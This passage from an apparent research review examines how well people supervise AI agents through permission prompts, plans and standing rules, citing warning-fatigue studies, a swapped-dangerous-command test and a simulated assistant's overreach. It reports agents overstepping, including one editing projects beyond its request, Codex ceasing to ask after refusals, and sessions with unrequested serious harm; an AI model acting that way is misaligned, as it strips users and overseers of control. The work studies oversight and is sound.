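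Privacy policies are an even clearer case. In *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies*, McDonald and Cranor (2008) estimated that an American internet user would need about 200 hours a year to read the policy of every website she visited. People who skip these policies may care about privacy but not have time to read them.

The same reasoning applies to a permission request. Suppose that a user will approve the request unless reading it reveals a problem. Reading is then worth the effort if

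p × L × d > c

where p is the probability that the request is bad, L is the loss if she approves a bad one, d is the probability that reading would reveal the problem, and c is the cost of reading. She pays c every time. She avoids the loss only if the request is bad and she can tell, so the average saving is p × L × d.

Suppose an agent asks to archive an email, one such request in a thousand is a mistake, and each mistake costs the user $20 worth of trouble. If careful reading would catch half of the mistakes, it saves her 0.001 × $20 × 0.5, or one cent per request on average. If reading takes ten seconds and her time is worth $18 an hour, it costs her five cents, so she is better off approving the request without reading it carefully.

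Now suppose an add-on she has never used asks for permission to make payments from her account. She thinks there is a one in a hundred chance that something is wrong, and she could lose $2,000. If she again has an even chance of spotting the problem, reading saves her $10 on average. Two minutes of reading costs 60 cents, so this time she should read.

These numbers are invented, but the condition shows why better wording can matter even to people who are trying to save effort. Anyone who can't understand a request has a low d, and Felt's participants could fully explain only 39% of the permissions on their own phones. If a summary leaves out a danger, d is zero for that danger, and there is no point in reading the summary to find it, however much is at stake.

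The account has some weak points. People don't know p, and their own experience is a poor guide to it when bad requests are rare. If one request in a thousand is bad, someone who approves fifty a week has about a 61% chance of seeing no bad ones in ten weeks, the same record she would have if the agent never made a mistake. She may also leave other people out of L, such as the colleagues who receive a confidential file because she approved the wrong email.

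A user has to look at a request to find out whether it is worth reading. If a payment request looks like the fifty archiving requests before it, she will probably give it only the attention that an archiving request deserves. Skipping routine requests is sensible only if she can easily recognise the exceptions, and habituation makes them harder to recognise.

### Do people always click through?

Security experts have often assumed that users will dismiss any warning that stands between them and what they want. To test this, Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, measured how often Firefox and Chrome users clicked through to the page after seeing a warning. Their data covered 25.4 million warnings shown during normal browsing in the spring and early summer of 2013.

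| Warning | Clicked through in Firefox | Clicked through in Chrome | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% | Very rare |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% | Very rare |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% | Common |

Most people heeded five of the six warnings, contrary to the claim that users always click through. The exception was Chrome's certificate warning, which appeared when the browser couldn't verify a website's identity. This can mean that an attacker is intercepting the connection, but often the site's owner has just misconfigured it. Earlier research found that a fifth of the thousand most popular secure sites triggered a false warning for this reason. By contrast, malware and phishing warnings came from a list of dangerous sites that had a negligible error rate.

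This pattern roughly matches the cost-benefit account's prediction, since users ignored warnings more often when the warnings were usually wrong. Akhawe and Felt say that clicking through a false certificate warning may be "safe and rational", but they also worry that frequent false alarms train people to dismiss real warnings.

False alarms can't be the whole explanation, because Chrome users clicked through certificate warnings twice as often as Firefox users. Some of the gap comes from how the researchers counted. Firefox by default remembered a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome repeated the warning on every visit. In Akhawe and Felt's example, someone turns back from one faulty site and visits another nine times. The click-through rate would be 50% in Firefox (one of two warnings) and 90% in Chrome (nine of ten) for the same behaviour. Chrome also completely blocked some important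 sites with certificate errors, which the researchers calculate could account for up to 15 points of the 37-percentage-point gap. The wording and appearance of the warnings probably contributed too, and the extra repetition in Chrome may have as well.

The timing data fit the idea that people pay less attention to what they see more often. Chrome displayed three main kinds of certificate error:

| Error | Share of certificate warnings | Clicked through | Time within which about half of click-throughs happened |
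|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown issuer | 56.0% | 81.8% | 1.7 seconds |
| Wrong site name | 25.0% | 62.8% | 2.2 seconds |
| Expired certificate | 17.6% | 57.4% | 2.7 seconds |

The most common error had the highest click-through rate and the fastest clicks. Akhawe and Felt read this as a sign of warning fatigue, but the result doesn't show whether people had stopped seeing the warning or had learned that it was usually harmless. An expired certificate may also have surprised them, because it often appears on a site that worked properly the week before.

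Some users clearly thought about their choices. In Firefox, people who wanted to continue past a certificate warning reached a second dialog with a ticked box that made the exception permanent. They unticked the box 21% of the time. In those cases, they were willing to visit the site but not to trust it permanently. But users rarely sought more detail, clicking Chrome's "Help me understand" button on 1.6% of certificate warnings.

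Everyone in the sample had agreed to share usage data, and the Firefox certificate figure comes from users of pre-release versions, who may be more technical than most. The browsers have also changed since 2013. Emily Stark, who worked on Chrome's security, has argued from later data that people heed well-designed warnings. The share of Chrome users who turned back at a certificate warning rose from 37% to 62% after Google redesigned the warning.

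Malware warnings have an advantage over permission summaries, though, because they appear only when the browser has found something wrong. Seeing one is therefore evidence of danger. A permission summary appears before every task, including the harmless ones. In that respect it is more like Chrome's certificate warning or a cookie notice.

### Consent fatigue

Cookie notices, which ask website visitors to accept tracking, are probably the most familiar source of consent fatigue. Someone with consent fatigue may still notice the request, unlike a habituated user, but pick whichever option makes it go away.

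In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020) ran a field experiment with 40 participants to test how the design of consent notices affects people's answers. Removing the reject button from the first page, so that refusing took more steps, raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. Offering more detailed choices on the first page lowered consent by 8 to 20 points. Whether the notice was a banner or blocked the whole page made no difference.

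If participants gave up a preference because of an extra click or two, either it wasn't very strong or they didn't expect refusing to achieve much. Either explanation would fit the cost-benefit account, with the effort of refusing added to the effort of reading. The experiment varied the notices' design rather than their number, so it can't show that people became less careful as they saw more notices.

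Extra clicks had much less effect on browser warnings. Akhawe and Felt found that Chrome's malware warning, which took two clicks to dismiss, had a higher click-through rate than Firefox's, which took one. They suggest that people make one decision about a warning and then carry it out, however many clicks it takes. Someone who wants to visit a particular page has a reason to keep clicking, whereas few people open a news site to refuse cookies.

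Answering many unimportant requests may also affect how people answer important ones. In *Trained to Accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) varied a consent dialog shown to about 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. People were more likely to agree when the dialog looked like a software licence agreement, which almost everyone accepts unread. In a passage quoted by Vance and colleagues, Böhme and Köpsell concluded that the automatic response seems to "spill over" from such agreements to decisions about safety and privacy. The Batman notices raise the same concern, but this study tested a real product with a real choice about consent.

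### Once per task or fifty times a week

Suppose one person delegates two or three tasks a week and approves a summary at the start of each. Another approves fifty separate requests a week. How would we expect each person's attention to change over time?

If habituation is the main problem, the person with fifty requests will start to look less closely on the first day, perhaps by the second request. She will recover somewhat each night, but not fully. The person with two or three summaries has days between them and should lose much less attention. The gap between summaries protects her, so someone who delegates ten tasks every working day will see fifty summaries a week and can expect the same trouble as with fifty separate requests. Writing a new summary for each task won't help much if every summary looks the same, because most of Bravo-Lillo's participants didn't immediately notice a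 new message in a familiar dialog.

The cost-benefit account also favours the single summary, but for a different reason. Each archiving request has a one in a thousand chance of costing $20, and reading one saves a cent on average but takes five cents' worth of time. A summary of fifty such requests covers fifty times the risk, so reading it would save 50 cents on average if it still revealed half of the problems. If reading it takes a minute, that costs 30 cents in time, so the summary is worth reading.

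That result depends heavily on d. A user who reads a request to archive a particular email can see which email it is, while one who reads a summary written beforehand may learn only that the agent will tidy the inbox. If the summary reveals a fifth of the problems instead of half, reading it saves 20 cents and is no longer worthwhile. Reading a vague summary can therefore waste time even for someone who sees it once a month and gives it her full attention.

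The accounts imply different remedies for the person with fifty requests. If she is habituated, changing the look of each request should restore some of her attention, as it did for the students in the app store. If she is skipping the requests because they are nearly always fine, a red background won't keep her reading for long, but a credible sign that a particular request is riskier than usual might get her to read it.

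Akhawe and Felt recommend limiting the number of warnings people see. This makes sense for agents whether attention fades because requests are repetitive or because they rarely need refusing. Removing harmless requests reduces repetition and makes each remaining request more likely to be one the user should refuse.

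## How well do people judge an agent's requests one at a time?

In the largest test so far, about six in seven people approved a clearly dangerous command when an agent asked to run it. People did much better in a browser game where they knew dangerous commands were common, but they still missed about a third of them.

A per-action prompt should be easier to judge than a summary, because it covers one action that is about to happen. Most of the evidence comes from programmers, who should be good at judging these prompts. Their agents ask to run commands, which are typed instructions to the computer that can do anything from listing the files in a folder to deleting them.

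### One dangerous command among the routine ones

Anthropic published the test in August 2026, in the article announcing that Claude Code would switch to automated review by default. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what they were told was a coding study. Anthropic describes them as developers in its chart of the results. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the test measured their answers to permission prompts. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

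Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) blocked the command, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 137 of the 143 that the testers blocked.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. Habituation could explain this decline, or testers may have reasonably concluded that the agent's requests were always fine. The article doesn't explain how the researchers chose the moment for the swap, so some of the decline could also come from differences between testers. If hasty testers got through more prompts, they would make up more of the late group.

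Tiredness during the session can't explain most of the failures, since about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even when it came early. They may have picked up the habit of clicking "approve" from other software, failed to recognise the danger, or not minded what happened to a test machine.

### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

People approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use. Anthropic accepts that most of these prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but still takes the high approval rate as a sign that many users approve requests without thinking.

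We can't conclude that from the figure alone. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect supervisor would approve the other 999, or 99.9%, which is higher than the real approval rate. Someone who approves 97% refuses 30 requests in that thousand, and we can't tell from the rate whether the dangerous one is among them. The rate also leaves out commands that run without a prompt because users have allowed them in advance, often under very broad rules.

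Changes in the approval rate are just as hard to interpret. An earlier Anthropic engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put it at 93%. Users may have become less careful since then, or Claude may now propose fewer commands worth refusing.

The experiment avoids this problem because every tester saw a command that should have been refused. But Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands, so we can't tell from the 13.6% catch rate how much attention they paid. If they refused 3% of ordinary prompts, as Claude Code users do, a dangerous command made them four or five times as likely to refuse. After 50 prompts, however, they caught only 5% of dangerous commands, which is not much above that 3%. And if they refused 13% of everything, they couldn't tell dangerous commands from harmless ones.

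There is also some evidence from real projects that people approve harmful actions when their own work is at stake. Anthropic took Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had an AI model grade how much harm each one contained and whether the user had asked for it. Among flagged sessions in which people approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, on the level of deleting records from a live database. The figure for flagged sessions with automated review was 2.4%. The comparison between the two groups is weaker evidence, because users chose which mode to work in, and those doing riskier work may have preferred to approve actions themselves. The 6.3% figure also doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary sessions, because the sample included only flagged ones.

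### What the testers had to lose

The testers worked in an environment set up for the study that contained none of their own files. A command that would ruin a real project might do no harm there, and a tester who realised this had little reason to refuse it.

An older experiment suggests how much it could matter whether people are using their own accounts. In *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007) had 67 customers of one bank do tasks on its website. Some logged in to their own accounts, while others played a doctor with an invented account. For the last task, the researchers replaced the password page with a full-page security warning. Of the participants whose responses they could confirm, 64% of those using their own accounts stopped at the warning (14 of 22), compared with 37% of the role players (13 of 35). The researchers had told about half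 of the role players that the doctor worried about security, but this didn't make them more careful.

These groups are small, but they give good reason to think that the 13.6% catch rate is too low for people working on their own files. A higher rate probably wouldn't change the conclusion. Even if having something to lose doubled the rate, people would still approve nearly three dangerous commands in four.

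Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the experiment can't show how catches are spread across people. Everyone might have a one-in-seven chance of catching each dangerous command, in which case per-action prompts protect nobody well. Or one tester in seven might read everything and catch nearly every dangerous command while the others catch none, in which case the prompts protect that careful minority very well. In its earlier post, Anthropic told people who carefully check every action by hand that switching to the automated check was "arguably a regression", and it recommended careful human review for high-stakes systems.

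Anthropic had an interest in the result, which it used to justify changing its product. Its article also doesn't list the commands, so readers can't check whether the danger was clear.

### When people know that threats are common

The browser game gives a more favourable picture. Players supervise a programming agent and approve or deny its commands against the clock. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports more than 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions, or about ten per play. Roughly 34% of the commands were threats, and players knew they were meant to spot them.

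On average they missed one threat in three. How often they did so depended heavily on the kind of threat:

| Kind of threat | Missed |
|---|---|
| Obviously destructive, such as deleting everything on the disk | 11.7% |
| Lasting changes to settings or scheduled jobs | 23.8% |
| Sending data elsewhere or running outside code | 33.4% |
| Reaching beyond the project, such as reading saved login keys | 35.0% |

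Players also blocked many harmless commands. They refused 45% of requests to clear out a folder of generated files, which programmers do all the time, and 59% of requests to fetch software packages from a company's own server. These were among the harmless commands that players blocked most, and scalex.dev gives no overall false alarm rate. Some players were probably reacting to deletion itself rather than working out what the agent would delete, which may partly explain the good result for destructive commands.

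Players caught every threat in 35.2% of cases, but some did it by refusing nearly everything. Only 20.8% caught every threat while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. Seven percent approved every command they saw.

Some requests had no right answer. Players split almost evenly on whether to let the agent read a file of personal settings, because some programmers keep passwords in that file and others don't. A real user might do better than the players because she would know what was in her own file and would usually have more time. The game's author thinks the time limit resembles the pressure to finish work quickly. Misses fell over the first few commands and rose again towards the end. Attention may have been fading, or the time limit may just have made players rush to fit in a few more commands.

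### Expectation and motivation

The players caught about 66% of threats, while Anthropic's testers caught 13.6%. The two groups saw different commands, and people who choose to play a game about agent security may know more than most about the subject. But the largest difference is probably that the players were expecting threats.

Psychologists have studied for years how people search for rare targets, such as weapons in X-ray images of luggage. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared how people performed when about half of the images contained a target with how they performed when few did, most often 2% to 5%. People were much less willing to report a target when targets were rare, although their ability to tell targets from other things didn't reliably change. In some experiments,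 making targets rarer raised the share that people missed from 10% to between 30% and 40%.

A tester in Anthropic's study could therefore have approved the dangerous command despite being able to recognise it, because the previous forty requests had been fine. The effect was larger when people learned after every answer whether they had been right. People who supervise agents get a rough version of this feedback. When they approve a request and nothing goes wrong, they become a little more confident about the next one.

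Searching a picture differs from reading a command, though, and Caruso and colleagues found signs that small studies with weak results had gone unpublished, which would exaggerate the effect. The difference in miss rates between the game and the experiment, about 34% versus 86%, is also bigger than these studies usually find, so rarity is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Motivation probably accounts for some of the rest. The game took points away for mistakes and froze for a couple of seconds after each one. Anthropic's testers had no visible reward for judging prompts well, since they didn't know anyone was measuring it. They had been hired to do a coding task, and each refusal risked holding it up. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that unequal rewards for different targets made people faster and more accurate at finding the rare ones, but when reward and frequency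 favoured different targets, frequency had the stronger effect.

Seeing an agent fail can make people more cautious, though perhaps not for long. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) watched 36 people complete six short programming tasks with an agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and failed the automatic checks in two others, where a comment pointed to the problem. In the remaining two, the code contained a defect that the checks missed. Participants had been told in advance that the checks covered only the basics.

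When a hidden defect came straight after a visible failure, participants caught and fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When a task with correct code came in between, they did so in 1 of 11. If the pattern holds, one trouble-free task was enough to undo most of the benefit of having just seen a failure. But the samples are small, and overall participants caught hidden defects about as often before they had seen a visible failure as after. They were also checking finished work rather than answering permission prompts.

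Ordinary use differs from both the game and Anthropic's experiment. People at their own computers have more to lose than the testers had, but they probably see dangerous requests even less often. The game comes closer to measuring how well people spot dangerous requests when they are looking for them, while the experiment comes closer to measuring what they let through when they aren't looking. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, people supervised a simulated agent, and those who decided on each action themselves let through 40.3% of the overreach they were shown, which is much closer to the rate in the game.

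### What programmers say they do

In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues asked people who use agents in software work how they handle permission requests. They interviewed 18 people between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 others about the main themes from the interviews. Eight of the 115 had never noticed an agent asking for permission, so 107 answered the questions about requests.

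Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, 31.8% said they check only the part they think matters, such as the file name, and 20.6% said they approve by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer. A third said they had become less careful over time, and Salerno and colleagues suspect that the true share is higher.

The interviews help explain why. One person said that reading every request would defeat the purpose of a tool meant to save time, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another worried about permissions at first, but stopped once the requests started to look alike. A third said they had three hours to deliver some work and read nothing.

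People were more confident about their understanding than about their reading. Of all 115 respondents, 73.0% believed that they fully understood their agent's behaviour. Yet 62.6% doubted whether agents were doing what they claimed, so at least a third of respondents must have given both answers. Someone can know how an agent generally works and still distrust its account of a particular step, but calling that "full understanding" seems an overstatement. The interviewees, who answered in their own words instead of picking an option, were less confident, and almost half described their understanding as partial or absent. One said, "I only understand the output of what it's giving me."

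About three quarters of respondents said they look harder at requests to change or delete something or to gain higher privileges, and 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. But users can follow that rule only if they recognise when a request involves sensitive data. Players of the browser game approved 35% of the commands that reached beyond the project, a group that included attempts to read saved login keys.

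One interviewee had refused several requests from Codex while it was in a mode that was supposed to ask first. After a while, Codex stopped asking and carried on, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusals.

Another survey suggests that being careful in general doesn't make people careful with prompts. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use programming agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking at it closely. They may have thought that reviewing the code was enough, but a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code. Developers who were aware of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, approved actions without close review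 more often than others. The survey can't show why, but one possibility is that the people who use agents most freely also see the most incidents.

### Feeling careful and being careful

The catch rate in Anthropic's experiment was less than a third of the roughly 48% we would expect if 47.7% of programmers really read every request carefully and careful reading were enough to catch a clearly dangerous command.

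This doesn't prove that Salerno's respondents exaggerated. They were different people from those tested, describing work they cared about, and some of them may read deletion requests closely but approve requests to open a file with little attention. People's reports of their own attention can also be roughly accurate, as they were in Felt and colleagues' Android study. The gap could also arise because people read a command but don't understand what it would do. Nobody has yet asked users how carefully they read an agent's requests and then tested the same users with a dangerous one.

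The closest evidence comes from the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, which asked participants after each task how confident they were that the finished code met all the requirements. Participants missed 43 of the 71 hidden defects, and in 34 of those cases (79%) they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. They were nearly as confident when they had missed a defect as when they had caught one. Seeing their results halfway through the session didn't make their confidence a more reliable sign of whether they had caught the defects.

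Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, but experience with agents made no measurable difference to how many defects people caught. This suggests that ordinary users may not learn to supervise agents simply by using them.

Participants were somewhat better at judging how thoroughly they had checked. Sixteen of them caught one hidden defect and missed the other. On average, these sixteen rated themselves almost a point more thorough on a five-point scale for the task where they caught the defect. They had some sense of when they were checking more carefully than usual, but were much less able to tell whether they had checked carefully enough.

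## Do people decide better in advance than at each step?

In the most direct comparison so far, people who set rules for an agent in advance blocked less overreach than people who approved each action. But most of the advance rules required the agent to ask again later, so the people who set them had decided very little in advance.

### The case for deciding first

A per-action prompt appears when the user is busy with something else and has probably just approved several others. A standing rule lets her think about the question once, before any work depends on the answer. If she forbids an agent from deleting email, the rule applies equally to every request, including those made while she is asleep.

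In the survey of programmers by Salerno and colleagues, 50.5% of respondents said they set limits in advance, for example through configuration files or skills. One interviewee's team bars its agents from certain directories and commands. One respondent wanted agents confined to chosen folders and tools so they wouldn't have to pay attention all the time.

A crude rule can beat case-by-case judgement even when the user judges most cases correctly. Suppose that a share u of the actions in some category are unwanted. Each unwanted action that runs costs her L, and each wanted action that she blocks costs her B. Her catch rate is k, her false alarm rate is f, and answering a prompt costs her c in time. The average cost per action is then:

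| Rule | Average cost per action |
|---|---|
| Allow | u × L |
| Never | (1 − u) × B |
| Ask | u × (1 − k) × L + (1 − u) × f × B + c |

If one deletion in ten is a mistake costing $50, and blocking a deletion the user wanted costs her $1 because she has to do it herself, then "allow" costs an average of $5 per action and "never" costs 90 cents. If she catches 60% of the mistakes, blocks 6% of the deletions she wanted and spends four cents' worth of time on each prompt, "ask" costs about $2.09. She would have to catch about 84% of the mistakes for "ask" to become cheaper than "never".

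These numbers are invented, and the best rule depends on them. If each blocked action cost her $20, "never" would cost $18 and "ask" about $3. To pick the right rule, she has to estimate u, L and B before the agent does anything.

### What the user doesn't know yet

The main argument against deciding in advance is that a rule covers situations the user hasn't seen, and what she wants may vary between them.

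Mazurek and her co-authors interviewed 33 people in 15 households about access to their files at home, and found that people's ideal rules were complicated and that setting them in advance often wasn't enough. Mazurek, Klemperer and colleagues (2011) then had people spend a week using a simulated system that asked them to decide about access when a request arrived. People's wishes often depended on the situation, in ways that are hard to write into a conventional set of rules. Deciding on request also had clear disadvantages, though the researchers didn't think them insurmountable.

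Agents make the problem harder because they choose their own actions. Developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) set limits beforehand, such as bans on certain code libraries, but said they "never know" for certain how an agent will behave. Some therefore tested agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes do little damage.

An agent can also obey a rule and still do something its user didn't want. One programmer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project. The agent also changed other projects, which the permission allowed but the programmer hadn't asked for. In the survey, 22.4% of respondents said they refuse blanket permissions and prefer to answer each time, perhaps because of this risk.

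### Four rules for a simulated day

Ting Yan compared the two approaches in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* The participants were 113 US residents who didn't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one scripted day of email and calendar tasks, then a trip to the airport, then travel planning.

The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for its assigned tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's private messages. Participants used one of three designs:

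- 34 people approved or denied every action.
- 44 people had automated review. A language model let eight actions run and referred the other ten to the user, including all seven overreach actions.
- 35 people set four standing rules before the day began. They chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five necessary actions, such as looking up the travel time to the airport, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

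Everyone saw the same plain descriptions of the actions. Yan assigned each action to its category by hand, so mistakes by an automatic labeller couldn't affect the result. The paper tests automatic labelling separately.

People who approved each action blocked 59.6% of the overreach, people with automated review blocked 53.9%, and people who wrote standing rules blocked 39.6%. In Yan's adjusted analysis, the rule-writers blocked 20.1 percentage points less than those who approved each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1), which means they allowed about 1.4 more overreach actions per person. The gap between standing rules and automated review was 14.5 points, but it was no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. In all three groups, nearly all the necessary actions went ahead.

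The rules reduced interruptions from 18 prompts per person to an average of 10.9, but they saved little time because people had to write them first. Rule-writers spent 129 seconds in total on rules and prompts, compared with 142 seconds for people who approved everything, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Yan expects the rules to save more time with longer use, since people write them only once.

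### Most of the rules were "ask"

The 35 rule-writers made 140 rules between them. They chose "ask" for 114, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Sixteen of them chose "ask" for all four categories.

Most of the overreach therefore came back to the user as a prompt. Of the 245 overreach actions in this group (seven for each person), "never" rules blocked 31, "allow" rules let 15 run, and "ask" rules sent 199 back to the user, who approved 133 of them. This was a much higher approval rate than in the other groups, and the pattern held for every one of the seven actions:

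| Overreach action | Approved, every action reviewed by the user | Approved, automated review | Approved, "ask" rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
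| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

These approvals account for all of the rule-writers' disadvantage. If they had approved the 199 actions at the same 40% rate as the people who reviewed everything, they would have blocked about 61% of the overreach, slightly more than that group did. The few rules that decided an action in advance, "allow" and "never", also did fairly well, blocking 31 of the 46 overreach actions they covered (67%). This is weak evidence that people decide better in advance, because it rests on 26 rules, and people probably wrote firm rules only where they felt strongly.

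One reason so few people committed is that three of the four categories mixed actions they would want with actions they wouldn't. A "never spend money" rule would have stopped the lounge pass, but also the ride to the airport. Before the day began, participants had judged two examples from each category, and in 66 cases a rule-writer answered the two differently. In 53 of those cases the rule-writer chose an "ask" rule, which seems sensible when a category is too broad.

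But people also chose "ask" when their answers to the two examples didn't conflict. In 22 cases, a rule-writer had answered "never" to both examples or "allow" to both. They chose the matching rule in only half of these cases.

The private-data category is the clearest case. Both private-data actions that day were overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked them without affecting the assigned tasks. Ten of the 35 people chose "never", two chose "allow" and 23 chose "ask". Choosing "ask" was reasonable, because they couldn't have known that no legitimate request would come, and a real assistant will sometimes need to read a message. But it protected them only if they then refused the requests they didn't want, and those 23 people approved 32 of the 46 prompts they received about their bank transactions and private messages.

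Some of these approvals contradicted what the same people had said a few minutes earlier. In 56 cases, someone had answered "never" to an example of one kind of overreach but set an "ask" rule for the category, and then received a prompt for that kind of action. They approved it in 24 of the 56 cases, and 17 of the 35 rule-writers did so at least once. The approvals didn't break anyone's rules, since the rule was "ask". People may have changed their minds for good reasons once they saw the request, or they may have found it harder to refuse a specific, helpful-sounding offer than to reject the idea in general. The results don't distinguish between these explanations.

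Participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control. Their ratings of control, effort, uncertainty, understanding and willingness to use the design for a real assistant didn't reliably differ between groups.

### How far to trust the result

The approval rates alone can't show that writing an "ask" rule makes people more likely to approve the resulting requests. People who reviewed everything received prompts for all seven overreach actions, while rule-writers received prompts only in categories where they had chosen "ask". Rule-writers who forbade access to private data never saw prompts about it, so those who did see them were probably more permissive than average.

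Counting every overreach action, whether or not it produced a prompt, gives some idea of how much this matters. In the rules group, 148 of 245 such actions ran (60%), compared with 40% in the group that reviewed everything. The gap shrinks from about 26 points to about 20.

The cause of the remaining gap is unclear because the designs differed in several ways at once. Fewer prompts can't fully explain it, since people with automated review received even fewer and approved 46%. Perhaps people who have just told an agent to ask first feel they have already taken precautions, so they relax, but Yan didn't collect people's reasons.

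Another doubt is that 19 of the 35 people in the rules group weren't randomly assigned. Yan assigned the first wave of participants to the three designs at random, then recruited these 19 for the rules group alone because it was much smaller than the others. Among the first wave only, the gap between the rule-writers and those who approved each action was slightly larger, at 25.0 points, with an interval from 9.8 to 40.2.

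That is reassuring, but the first wave had only 16 rule-writers, compared with 34 and 44 people in the other groups. If people had been equally likely to get each design, a split that uneven would occur by chance well under 1% of the time. More people may have given up when they had to write rules, in which case those who stayed may not have been typical.

"Overreach" here also means any action outside the assigned task, even if the user wouldn't object to it. Almost everyone approved the call to the airport, and many people would welcome it. Rule-writers still did worse when that call is excluded, approving 61% of the remaining prompts, compared with 32% for people who reviewed everything.

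The session took about 11 minutes and involved nobody's own money or messages. People might write stricter rules for their own bank account, or revise their rules after a bad experience. They might also be more willing to commit to narrower rules, such as one that allows messages to one person. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against using four broad categories with an "ask" option than against standing rules in general.

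### Why do people reject plans more often than prompts?

Anthropic reports, however, that in real usage, Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of per-action prompts. This gap might mean that people judge better before the work begins.

People seem to spend longer reviewing a plan than approving a single action. In *WAYPOINT*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) had 16 developers plan two new features for a bookmark manager, one with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex and the other with the researchers' own review tool. In the ordinary mode, reviewing and revising a plan took 8.2 minutes on average, including the time the agent spent on revisions. Yan's participants who approved every action spent about eight seconds on each. But a plan contains far more than a single action, and the two studies used different tasks.

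Users can also refuse a plan more easily than a command that comes halfway through a job. They lose little by sending back a plan because no work has started, but refusing the command may stall the job. Deciding early has this advantage even if users read plans and commands with equal care.

But a high rejection rate may not mean that people are catching dangerous actions. Felder and colleagues recorded 39 plans in the ordinary plan mode, and developers asked for changes to 21 of them (54%). The developers were revising drafts, and all 16 sessions ended with an approved plan. If Anthropic counts each draft separately, its 39% rejection rate could also reflect revisions.

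The developers' requests fit this explanation. Felder and colleagues sorted the developers' comments in the ordinary mode into 54 separate requests. Twelve concerned how the plan was presented, eleven asked for clarification and eight were about steering the agent or the session. Seven corrected or added something the software should do, and six asked for tests or evidence. None of the categories was about safety, though people planning a feature for a bookmark manager had little reason to raise it. A study would have to plant a dangerous step in a plan to find out how many people notice it.

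People also tend to ask for a plan when a task is large or unfamiliar, which is when an agent is most likely to misunderstand them. Plan rejection rates vary between products. Felder and colleagues cite a deployment of another programming system, HULA, in which engineers approved 82% of the plans.

People can approve plans carelessly too. Before building their tool, Felder and colleagues interviewed ten people who used programming agents. Six said they skimmed plans, limited their time on them or skipped them. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could undo the work or expected to check the result. One would read at most a page before accepting.

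### Does reading a plan lead to better judgement?

Even a careful reader can approve a bad plan. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill or booking a flight. An agent running on an older model wrote a plan and then carried it out in a simulation. Some participants could edit the plan beforehand, some could check and correct each action as it came up, some could do both, and the rest could do neither.

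Being able to edit plans didn't make people better at telling good ones from flawed ones. In one task, the user wanted two currency exchanges, but the plan put both in one step, and the agent could perform only one action per step. Among people who couldn't edit this plan, 80% to 89% trusted it to produce the right outcome, though it never did. Among those who could edit it, only 10% to 13% got the right outcome. Editing also made the good plans slightly worse on average.

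Two other tasks started with flawed plans, and most people trusted those as well. Their trust was somewhat reasonable, because the agent often succeeded despite the flaws. For example, the credit card plan gave the right result 78% of the time when it ran with no human involvement.

People couldn't have caught some mistakes by reading the plan more carefully, because the agent made them only while carrying it out. For a trip to Japan, the agent wrote a correct plan but then tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. It succeeded 3% to 6% of the time when people couldn't intervene during the task, and 22% to 23% of the time when they could check each action.

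A better layout may not fix poor understanding either. When developers used Felder and colleagues' review tool, they spent more than twice as long on review, felt more in control and were more willing to let the agent carry out the plan, but they did no better on a short quiz about the code and the plan.

### Rules that allow more than they seem to

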